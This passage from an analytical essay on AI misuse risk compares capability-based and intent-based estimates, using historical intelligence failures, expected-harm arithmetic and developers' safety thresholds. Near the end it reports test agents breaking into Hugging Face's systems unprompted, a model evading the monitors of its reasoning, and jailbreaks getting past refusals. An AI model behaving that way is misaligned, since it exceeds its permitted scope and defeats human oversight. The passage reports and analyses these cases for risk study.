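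The main reply to these arguments is that particular bottlenecks kept past harm far below the ceiling, and AI may remove them. The Soviet Union had only a few ICBMs while the R-7 was its best missile. Once it had better missiles, it built them quickly, and by 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. An analyst who had learned from the missile gap to ignore Soviet production capacity would have been badly wrong within ten years.

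If AI raises the chance of success on three of the seven steps in Olvera's example from 50% to 90% each, the chance of completing the plan rises from 0.8% to 4.6%. That is still low for one attacker, but it is almost six times the earlier figure, and expected harm would rise by the same factor if the number of attempts stayed the same. If AI raises all seven steps to 90%, the chance of completing the plan is 48%. The ceiling can therefore stay far above the likely harm for years while a few hard steps remain, and the gap can then narrow quite suddenly once AI helps with those steps.

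The laboratory trial suggests that participants faced at least one bottleneck of the kind that better models remove. SecureBio and RAND researchers reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations, and report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models often gave wrong advice on a DNA assembly task (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the task as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41% for the hands-on part.

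If better advice had led all 60 people to choose the right materials, and they had then done the manual work as well as those who did choose correctly, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most able. But choosing the materials required analysis rather than manual skill, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential errors. These models also handle badly worded questions better.

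In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio also dispute how much protection tacit knowledge gives, objecting that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. In their view, the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people already have.

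The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group managed the cell culture task, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits an older argument by Revill and Jefferson, who study biological weapons, that information technology had already partly lowered the barrier. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, so basic skills that are easy to learn separately may still be hard to combine.

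AI seems less likely to remove the organisational barriers. It might have told Aum's scientists that their strain was harmless if they had asked, but it would not have given a secretive cult an experienced team or a reason to promote people for skill over loyalty. If AI allowed a small group to use fewer specialists, the group might avoid some of these problems, but it would still have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention.

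Trained biologists face fewer of the barriers that stopped the novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* suggests that AI agents can "raise the ceiling" for experts by letting them test and improve many more designs, and that automated laboratories may later take over some of the physical work. The ceiling could be much closer to the likely harm for experts than it is for novices. METR wants researchers to begin trials with experts now, but expects these trials to be substantially harder to run because expert teams are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

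## Whether intent can be known and stays stable

Practical bottlenecks explain part of the gap between the harm people could do and the harm they have done. Intent-based analysts attribute much of the rest to a shortage of willing attackers, and lower their risk estimates accordingly. This is sound only if they can estimate willingness reasonably well and that willingness doesn't change before they check again. Intelligence agencies have long tried to estimate the intent of states, with far more information than anyone has about the users of an AI model. Two of their failures show how such estimates can go wrong.

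### Egypt in 1973

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. The Agranat Commission (1974), which the Israeli government appointed to investigate the failure, put much of the blame on the assumptions, known as "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and disable its main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Israeli analysts knew that Egypt had an army on the Suez Canal, but they discounted the threat because they thought Egypt would choose to wait.

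In the days before the war, military intelligence received many warnings and saw enemy forces of unprecedented size at the front. It interpreted the Syrian forces as a defensive deployment and the Egyptian forces as an exercise, and rated the probability of war as low, or even "lower than low". Its director did not conclude that war was coming until early on the morning of the attack. He then predicted that it would start at 6 p.m., but it started at about 2 p.m.

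A strong belief about intent can make such evidence almost useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts put the chance of war in a given week at 2%, and that Egypt would certainly mass its forces before attacking. If it also masses them in one peaceful week out of ten, seeing them there raises the chance of war to 17%. But if analysts think Egypt would mass them for exercises in every peaceful week, seeing them there doesn't change the 2% estimate.

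The analysts also misjudged what Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted from a war. David Makovsky, quoted by Shalom (2024), says the governing assumption was that Egypt "would not start a war it could not win". American analysts made the same mistake. According to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, they did not explore whether leaders might risk defeat for political ends. An official American review from December 1973, quoted in Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, called the conclusions "starkly" wrong.

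The analysts applied the attacker's condition with the wrong definition of success. Suppose Egypt had a 5% chance of winning outright but a 60% chance of crossing the canal and holding some ground until other countries imposed a ceasefire. An analyst who counted only victory would have thought an attack irrational. Sadat needed only the second outcome to restart diplomacy, so by his definition an attack would have been 12 times as likely to succeed.

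Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, disputes the commission's account. He writes that the conception came from a real and very well-placed source, Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's previous president, and that Israel's error was failing to update it. Egypt had received Scud missiles, which could threaten Israeli cities in place of the aircraft it was waiting for. Sadat could also decide to fight before he had all the weapons he wanted. Ofer Israeli dates Sadat's decision to go to war to the autumn of 1972, about a year before the attack. Analysts were still relying on information about Egypt's intent that had once been accurate but was now out of date.

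Oren thinks the more serious mistake was about capability. About 36 hours before the war, Israel's leaders set aside the reassuring assessment and began to act as though an attack might come, but they trusted the regular army to hold the front without reserves. In Sinai, that meant one division facing five. If he is right, the case is weaker evidence against estimating intent than people usually assume.

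The commission recommended relying more on capability. It concluded that the chief of staff should have proposed a partial mobilisation at the start of that week, to keep Israeli forces in proportion to those facing them. It thought he should have proposed an extensive one by October 5, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. This rule would have worked in October, but it is expensive to follow every time. Israel had raised its readiness that spring after warnings of war, and no attack came.

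### The Soviet programme after 1972

The second failure lasted much longer. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. Soon afterwards it secretly expanded its own programme, largely through Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian drug industry. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

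Western governments had some warning in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found this plausible for years. Western governments grasped the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

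Many Western officials wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union shared their view that biological weapons had little military use, and so had no reason to break a treaty for them. Some people on the Soviet side also misjudged American intent, by assuming the Americans were acting as they were. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat manager who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had really ended their biological weapons program.

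A planner who assumed the worst from Soviet capability would have been closer to the truth here, though the same approach had produced the false belief in a missile gap about a decade earlier. Capability was also hard to observe, because vaccine factories can serve a weapons programme too. The Israeli error became obvious within hours because it ended in an attack. The Soviet programme never led to a known large-scale attack on another country, so the misreading could last 17 years.

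Both cases concern governments, whose decisions a few people can reverse in secret. Estimates of how willing states are to misuse AI have the same weakness. In the worm model, for example, the low willingness estimate for the strongest states depends largely on an outsider's view of what they would gain or lose. For private individuals, analysts estimate how many people in a large population would attempt misuse. One person's change of mind hardly affects that total, but it can still shift if many people change their minds for the same reason.

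### When an easier attack creates the wish

Intent can change when an attack becomes easier. A tool that makes success more likely can attract people who had never considered an attack, and can make one seem possible to someone who had a grievance but no plan.

Aircraft hijacking offers some evidence. Around 1970, people hijacked American airliners dozens of times a year, for ransom or to reach Cuba. In January 1973 the United States began to screen all passengers, and hijackings fell from about 30 in 1972 to a handful in 1973. Many potential hijackers evidently were not determined enough to look for a way around the metal detectors. An agreement that February between the United States and Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers also contributed, by raising the risk of punishment. Both measures reduced the number of people who tried without changing anyone's underlying grievances.

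If greater capability also makes people more willing to attempt an attack, the two effects multiply. Suppose an AI system makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed. There will be ten times as many successful attacks if the number of attempts stays the same, 20 times as many if it doubles, and 100 times as many if it also rises tenfold. An analyst who measured willingness before the system's release would expect only the tenfold increase. Righetti allows for increased willingness by doubling some of his attempt rates, but nobody has measured how much AI capability affects willingness.

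An attack can become easier without becoming more attractive. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei says the best objection to his own concern about biological weapons is the gap between what models make possible and what violent people choose to do. A biological attack might infect the attacker, offers little to someone with military fantasies, and is hard to aim at particular people. It could also take months of work, even with an AI system's help, and many disturbed people lack the patience.

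He nevertheless considers this "very flimsy protection" because motives can change for any reason or none. For example, he notes that serial killings were common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the decades after. He knows of no technological change that explains the shift, and thinks killers were copying one another.

Vehicle attacks show a similar pattern. After a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice in July 2016 and killed 86 people, attackers used vehicles in Berlin, London, Stockholm and Barcelona within 13 months. Almost all drivers remained harmless, so a large discount for intent was still correct, but a forecast based on the number of attacks in earlier years would have been much too low.

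### Whether motive and ability go together

Even a correct estimate of average willingness to attack can mislead, because the people who are able to attack may be more or less willing than everyone else. Amodei suspects they are less willing, because someone able to release a plague today would probably have a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so a lot to lose. He names exceptions such as Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs by mail, but thinks they are rare. He worries that AI could give an angry person without training the abilities of a virologist, and that society would then lose the protection it gets from how few people have both motive and skill.

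Many known terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to contradict the claim that the wish to attack is more common among less capable people. Amodei replies that even if the claim is true, those who manage a difficult attack will mostly be capable people. A study of past attackers therefore cannot show who would attack once attacks became easy.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to the limits of technology, and holds that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. The historical record fits this view and the opposite view equally well. If people who expect to fail seldom try, few attempts could mean either that few people want to attack or that many do but know they can't. Only a change in capability would show which explanation is right,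 and by then it might be too late to prepare.

Righetti and Amodei could both be right about the present, although Righetti gives biology PhDs a higher attempt rate than less qualified people, which looks like the reverse of Amodei's view. An attempt rate depends both on how many people have the motive and on how many of those go ahead. Suppose one PhD in a million and ten science graduates in a million want to cause an epidemic. If 30% of those PhDs but only 0.3% of those graduates go ahead, the attempt rates are 0.3 and 0.03 per million, the same as Righetti's.

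They would still disagree about the future. Righetti's doubling implies that 0.6% of the motivated graduates would attempt an attack with AI, up from 0.3% without it. If AI made them as likely to act as the motivated PhDs, the share would be 30%, a hundredfold rise. Evidence about how people with violent aims respond to a new, easier method would help more here than another count of past attacks.

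An invented example shows how much the correlation matters. A country has 10,000 experts, half of whom are able to carry out an attack, and 1 million novices, 0.1% of whom are able. Willingness, the probability that an able person tries in a given year, is one in a million for experts and ten in a million for novices. An AI system then raises the share of novices who are able to 10%.

| | Before AI | With AI |
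|---|---|---|
| Able experts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Able novices | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| All able people | 6,000 | 105,000 |
| Expected attempts by experts a year | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Expected attempts by novices a year | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| All expected attempts a year | 0.015 | 1.005 |

Expected attempts rise 67-fold. An analyst who counted able people and applied one average willingness to all of them would find only a 17.5-fold rise, whatever average they used. That estimate is too low because nearly all the newly able people belong to the more willing group.

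If experts were more willing than novices, with ten in a million trying compared with one in a million, expected attempts would rise about threefold, from 0.051 to 0.15 a year. The same test result can therefore mean a threefold or a 67-fold increase, depending on how willingness correlates with skill, which the test does not measure.

The example also illustrates Amodei's point about educated terrorists. Experts are 1% of the population and a tenth as willing as novices, but they account for a third of expected attempts before AI. Someone who studied past attackers could easily conclude that expertise and violence are correlated. With AI, the experts' share of attempts falls to about 0.5%.

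Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether a biological attack is more likely to come from the many people with few resources or the few with a lot. They place attackers on a single scale of power, with many weak ones and very few strong ones, whereas the example gives each type of attacker its own willingness to attack. They model an attack as a chain of steps that stronger attackers are more likely to complete. They find that the likely perpetrator is powerful, even though weak attackers are far more numerous, but that weaker attackers can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

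A simple example with invented numbers shows the same pattern. Suppose 10,000 weak attackers each have a 30% chance of completing any one step, and ten strong attackers each have a 90% chance. If everyone tries once and the attack has ten steps, the strong attackers are expected to succeed about 3.5 times in total and the weak ones 0.06 times. If the attack has three steps, the strong attackers are expected to succeed about seven times and the weak ones 270 times. An AI system that let attackers skip steps could therefore change which group a government should worry about most.

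Differences in willingness can also reverse which group is more dangerous. If the strong attackers were states, and only a hundredth as likely to try as the weak ones, they would succeed an average of 0.035 times in the ten-step case, less often than the weak attackers. To compare the dangers, an analyst has to know both how power is distributed and how willingness varies with it.

### How far willingness can be measured

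Expected attempts equal the number of able people times their willingness, so a tenfold error in willingness causes a tenfold error in the estimate. If willingness in the example were a tenth of the assumed value for both groups, we would expect 0.1 attempts a year with AI, and the chance of at least one attempt that year would be about 10%. At the assumed value the chance is 63%, and at ten times that value an attempt is practically certain.

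A tenfold error in the number of able people would matter just as much, but laboratory trials can reduce that error. Willingness to do something very rare is much harder to estimate. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million able people would make an attempt each year takes about 3 million person-years of able people without an attempt. That would take 500 years with the 6,000 able people in the example before AI, or about 29 years with 105,000, assuming investigators noticed every attempt and nobody's motives changed in the meantime.

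Analysts can learn about willingness sooner for common kinds of misuse. Fraud attempts are so frequent that a bank can measure how their number changes from month to month. For mass-casualty attacks, analysts have to borrow rates from other crimes or ask experts, and both methods produce wide ranges. Estimates of how willing criminal groups are to release a worm, for example, run from 4% to 90%.

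A poor estimate of intent can be far better than none. An analyst who assumed that every able person would attack would predict 105,000 attempts a year in the example, about 100,000 times too many. Even a willingness figure that is wrong by a factor of ten removes most of that error. Discounting for willingness becomes dangerous when the analyst treats the figure as exact or takes it from a time when the attack was much harder.

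### Harm that no user intended

Even a perfect estimate of human intent would miss some harm. AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to and no user stood to gain from it. Someone who knew the intentions of every person involved would have put the chance of a deliberate attack at zero.

Misuse estimates are right to leave such cases out, so whoever wants the total harm from an AI system has to add a separate estimate for them:

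*Harm without a malicious user = number of runs × chance of a harmful act per run × harm per act*

A capability test helps with this estimate, because an agent that cannot break into a network will not do so by accident. But the test shows only what the agents can do, and the formula requires the rate at which they do it without being asked.

An AI agent's tendency to do harm is in one respect easier to measure than a human's willingness to do it. A developer can run its agents many times and count how often they exceed their instructions. About 300,000 runs without a harmful act would show, at the 95% confidence level, that the rate is below one in 100,000. That is expensive but feasible, whereas nobody can run such repeated trials on potential terrorists. However, agents may behave differently outside the test. The Hugging Face break-in also began inside a test, so a developer measuring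 how often its agents do harm needs a test environment that they cannot leave.

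## Which estimate should govern which decision

A developer can isolate AI agents during a test long before it has a good estimate of the harm they might do. It can also add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model, which usually costs much more. Capability-first analysts want a high measured capability ceiling to trigger such precautions, because the first attack may come before the developer has a reliable estimate of intent. Critics answer that precautions cost money and keep useful tools from people who mean no harm, so developers should weigh these drawbacks against the harm they expect to prevent. The stronger argument depends on the decision, and mostly on how serious a mistake would be.

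### The break-even probability

A safeguard is worth buying if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. It breaks even when the probability of the attack is:

*p = C ÷ (L × e)*

Here *C* is the cost of the safeguard, *L* is the loss if the attack happens and *e* is the share of that loss the safeguard prevents. A $50 million safeguard that halves a $10 billion loss saves $5 billion if the attack happens, so it pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above 1%. The cost and the probability have to cover the same period.

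A developer using this rule needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the break-even point. The survey on computer worms produced estimates of 4%, 60% and 90% for the chance that at least one criminal gang or similar group would release a worm if able. If these groups were certainly able, all three estimates would justify the safeguard, and the developer would not need to settle the disagreement. But Halstead and Righetti put the chance that they are able at about 6%, which lowers the chance of an attack to 0.24%, 3.6% or 5.4%. The lowest figure is below the break-even point of 1%, so better evidence about willingness could change the decision.

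Even a very uncertain estimate can be enough to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Righetti valued the additional deaths from epidemic terrorism in his AI scenario at about $100 billion a year. A safeguard costing $50 million a year would pay for itself by preventing 0.05% of that harm. If his figure were 100 times too high, the safeguard would have to prevent 5% of the actual harm.

The cost should include losses to legitimate users, such as security staff who can no longer use a model to find flaws. The share of harm prevented, *e*, depends on how attackers respond. If attackers switch to a competitor's model and still cause half of the harm that the $50 million safeguard would otherwise prevent, *e* falls from 50% to 25% and the break-even probability doubles to 2%.

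### When a ceiling is enough

Since no probability can exceed 100%, a safeguard can never pay for itself if the loss times the prevented share (*L* × *e*) is less than the safeguard's cost (*C*). For example, if the safeguard costs $50 million and the prevented share is one half, the developer can reject it without estimating anyone's intent whenever the largest possible loss is below $100 million.

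The limit has to cover the total loss from all attackers over the period, so 100,000 frauds of $1,000 each would reach $100 million. The measured ceiling also has to be a true upper bound. The developer has to repeat the calculation when the bound expires.

A high capability ceiling can be enough to justify a cheap precaution. A $100,000 filter that halves a $10 billion loss breaks even if the probability of a serious attack is 0.002%, or one in 50,000. Few analysts could confidently put the probability lower than that, so the developer should add the filter without waiting for a study of attackers' motives. The same reasoning supports further testing or a short delay, but not withholding a widely useful model for years, which would cost much more and so raise the break-even probability.

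A developer can't withdraw published weights, so a short delay before publishing them is more valuable than the formula implies, particularly if tests due during the delay could change the decision.

### What the developers' thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses capability to decide when the company must act and likelihood to decide whether it has done enough. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release. One that reaches the higher Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. To judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI considers how likely severe harm would be with them in place. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

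Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to harm directly, while Anthropic's describe how much a model helps a particular type of attacker. Anterola and colleagues compared the three companies' wording in July 2026, and the table summarises the thresholds they considered most comparable.

| Developer and date of policy | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold | Example of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
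| OpenAI, April 2025 | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats (High) | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws (High) | Treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the biological threshold |
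| Anthropic, April 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use potentially catastrophic weapons (CB-1) | None | Treated Claude Opus 4 and later leading models as past CB-1 |

A model could reach OpenAI's cyber threshold but not Google DeepMind's if few attackers were likely to use it or defenders were well prepared. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what a decision-maker wants to know, but it is harder to check. A laboratory can test whether a model finds software flaws, but testing whether it adds expected harm at severe scale also requires modeling attackers and victims and agreeing on what "severe" means.

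Anthropic has found its own wording hard to apply. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, the company wrote that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1. Its policy has a second threshold, CB-2, for help to stronger groups seeking weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already give the "significant help" that CB-2 describes, if the wording is read literally. It did not apply the literal reading, and said it would probably revise the wording. The policy does not fix in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold, so outsiders have to rely on the company's argument about each model.

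Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and the median overall score was 18%. The developers had mostly said which abilities worried them, but not what probability of harm they would tolerate.

### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

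*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A developer or regulator first sets a risk threshold, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then uses a risk model to work out which capabilities would push risk above that limit, and sets its capability thresholds accordingly. For each new model, the developer relies mainly on the capability thresholds, because it can measure capability more reliably than risk.

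Righetti's figures for STEM graduates show how a regulator could set a capability threshold. With his central estimates for the other terms, each additional percentage point of laboratory success raises the annual chance of an epidemic by about 0.03 percentage points. If the regulator would accept an increase of 0.1 points, the threshold would be a rise in laboratory success of about 3 points. But Righetti's range for the attempt rate runs from a tenth of his central figure to ten times it, so the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 to 32 points. A threshold defined only by capability therefore still depends on a judgment about intent, which the developer may never have written down.

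Even the central figure of 3 points would be hard to use as a threshold, because the 2025 laboratory trial was far too small to detect a difference of that size. A regulator that chose it would need a much larger trial or a cheaper test that predicts laboratory success.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to set the risk threshold anyway. A company that states its limit before seeing the test results will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company treat cyber and biological risks consistently. Without one, it might spend heavily on the smaller risk because it chose a stricter capability threshold there.

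The main argument against risk thresholds is that the estimates are unreliable and that a company wanting to release a model has a motive to make them low. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the total. They also recommend that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. For example, if an estimate exceeds the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

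This is a sensible way to use an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten, but it leaves the company a lot of freedom. Koessler and colleagues would let it keep a capability threshold that appears too lax if the model is very beneficial or the risk estimate looks unreliable. Since nearly every estimate of catastrophic misuse looks unreliable, a company could use that exception almost every time. The risk threshold would constrain companies more if they had to publish the estimate and their reasons for overruling it.

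Other industries offer little help in choosing the limit itself. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's annual risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between limits of this kind, operators commonly have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, which is a stricter test than breaking even. If a regulator took the phrase to mean a cost ten times the benefit, the $50 million safeguard would be required at any probability above 0.1%, rather than above the break-even point of 1%.

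A limit on marginal risk also requires a baseline. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices in biology relative to the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a series of small improvements will eventually cross the threshold. Koessler and colleagues warn about a baseline that instead includes competitors' expected models. Each company could then justify being reckless because it expects the others to be. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors.

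### A proposal for common thresholds

Two releases in April 2026 showed why a shared threshold might be useful. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity and added safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, AISI's practice network, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the results did not trigger any requirements under it. Anthropic initially restricted access to the model anyway, but its policy did not require it to.

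Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all developers, which any company could make stricter. They start from expected harm and add up the marginal risk from several types of attack.

Cybercrime costs the world an estimated $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Based on that figure, unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add an estimated $68 billion a year. To keep the added cost below $1 billion, access controls would have to reduce attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access.

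Anterola and colleagues call these figures illustrative because they chose most of the inputs themselves. About $50 billion of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, and they assumed that defenders get no benefit from AI, although defenders can use it against phishing too. Without that $50 billion, the total would still be about $18 billion. The $1 billion limit is a weaker part of the calculation. They took it from a California law, where it refers to damage from a single incident, and applied it to a year's losses from many small crimes. By that standard, any model that raised global cybercrime by 0.2% would exceed the limit.

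The threshold they finally recommend does not depend on these sums. A developer would have to add safeguards if its model completed The Last Ones from start to finish within 100 million tokens, in a number of attempts fixed beforehand. They also require the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run does not decide the result. But with the type of interval they chose, a single completion always meets this condition. One success in ten, for example, gives a lower bound of about 0.25%. This is only a minor problem for the proposal, since one genuine completion is enough to show that the model has the ability.

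So although the proposal started from expected harm, its trigger was a capability test, much as Koessler and colleagues recommended. The harm calculation is more useful for the next decision because it indicates how much the developer's access controls would have to achieve.

Anterola and colleagues could not produce even an illustrative figure for biology. Analysts can check a cybercrime model against a long record of attempts, successes and losses. For sophisticated biological attacks, there have been effectively no recent successes, nobody has observed how often attackers complete the whole process, and death tolls are hypothetical. Experts can estimate these numbers, but there is no record to test their estimates against.

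They also found no biological test comparable to The Last Ones. Such a test would need to cover the whole process, leave room for better models to score higher, and produce results that several organisations could reproduce. Anthropic's trials with experts came closest. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and the published figures had no confidence intervals, so the differences could be due to chance.

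Anterola and colleagues suggest that a future threshold might use a similar ratio, such as a doubling of the attacker's chance of success. Koessler and colleagues point out a drawback of relative measures like this one. A rise from 0.001% to 0.002% and a rise from 10% to 20% are both doublings, but the second adds 10,000 times as much risk.

Righetti did estimate biological risk numerically, using much of the same limited evidence. The two positions are compatible because the numbers have different purposes. A range spanning a factor of 100 can show that a cheap safeguard is worthwhile, but an auditor cannot use it to decide whether a company has broken a rule.

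### What laws and official guidance ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would meet that definition but fall short of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company's practices fit California's law and the European Union's rules, says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

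According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The law therefore enforces whatever the developer promised, so a developer that promises little risks few fines. The fine is also small compared with a $50 million safeguard, so a developer that considered only the fine would not buy the safeguard.

The EU's AI Act addresses risk more directly. Koessler and colleagues quote a provision under which measures for the most advanced general-purpose models should reflect the "severity and probability" of the risks. A developer that reported only what its model can do would cover at most the severity, not the probability. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, under which they give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management.

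Guidance on misuse from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a marginal-risk approach, according to CSIS. This approach can identify a weakened barrier, but the developer also needs to know how many people want to get past that barrier to calculate expected harm.

Regulators also have to decide which models deserve this attention. The EU act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a reasonable first filter but a poor measure of risk. Computing power works especially badly as a measure for specialised biological tools. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, used about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 3,300 times fewer than the EU threshold.

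Smith, Rose and colleagues argue in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)* that governments should begin with the scientific literature and expert advice rather than capability tests. The tools are so varied that each type would need its own test, and designing one could reveal how to do something dangerous. Experts can survey many tools with few resources and recommend tests for the few that seem most worrying. A rough estimate of risk would then come before a measured capability ceiling, reversing the usual order.

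### After a model crosses the threshold

GPT-6 Astra shows what a developer has to decide once the ceiling is high. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this two weeks later. Astra had scored 100% on an exploit-writing benchmark. In expert-led tests, it had also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

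OpenAI's framework calls for a halt in development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller projects under stricter controls, restarted its largest run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3. The Critical rating raised the standard its safeguards had to meet but did not settle whether it would release the model. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, so its case for release already depended on safeguards rather than on the model being too weak to cause severe harm. At the Critical level, it also needed safeguards during development, and they had to prevent misuse of a more dangerous ability.

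The first safeguard is the model's refusals. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses automated filters, monitors suspicious accounts more closely and limits access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

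OpenAI concluded that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but neither this announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives a probability for the remaining risk. The overview also reports a weakness in the protection against harm that no user intended. When testers instructed Astra to evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning, it sometimes succeeded, and it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In ordinary tests, however, it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules.

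OpenAI's policy is still changing. In August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) organises safeguards by stage, from isolated environments during research to protection against misuse after release.

Anthropic reached a similar point earlier in biology. It first treated a model as past CB-1 in May 2025, and by April 2026 it had done the same for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Once every leading model is past a threshold, the threshold no longer helps the company choose between them. Its decisions then depend on how well the safeguards work and whether a model is approaching CB-2. The division of labour that Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 also becomes harder to maintain, because developers can no longer base most decisions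 on capability thresholds and have to rely more on uncertain estimates of the remaining risk.

Restricting access partly avoids this problem by making intent easier to study. Suppose 100 million people can use a model and one in 100,000 would misuse it for a serious attack, which makes 1,000 potential attackers. If the developer instead admits only 5,000 security professionals, and the rate among them is the same, the expected number of attackers is 0.05. Even if attackers seek access so eagerly that the rate among those admitted is ten times higher, the expected number is only 0.5. The developer can also check who applicants are and why they want the model, which it could never do for the whole public.

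These figures assume that only approved people use the model. Anterola and colleagues want independent auditors to measure how often identity checks admit the wrong person, how often criminals take over approved accounts and how well the developer protects the weights from theft. A developer that publishes its weights has no such controls to audit, so its decision still depends on how many people in the whole population would misuse the model.
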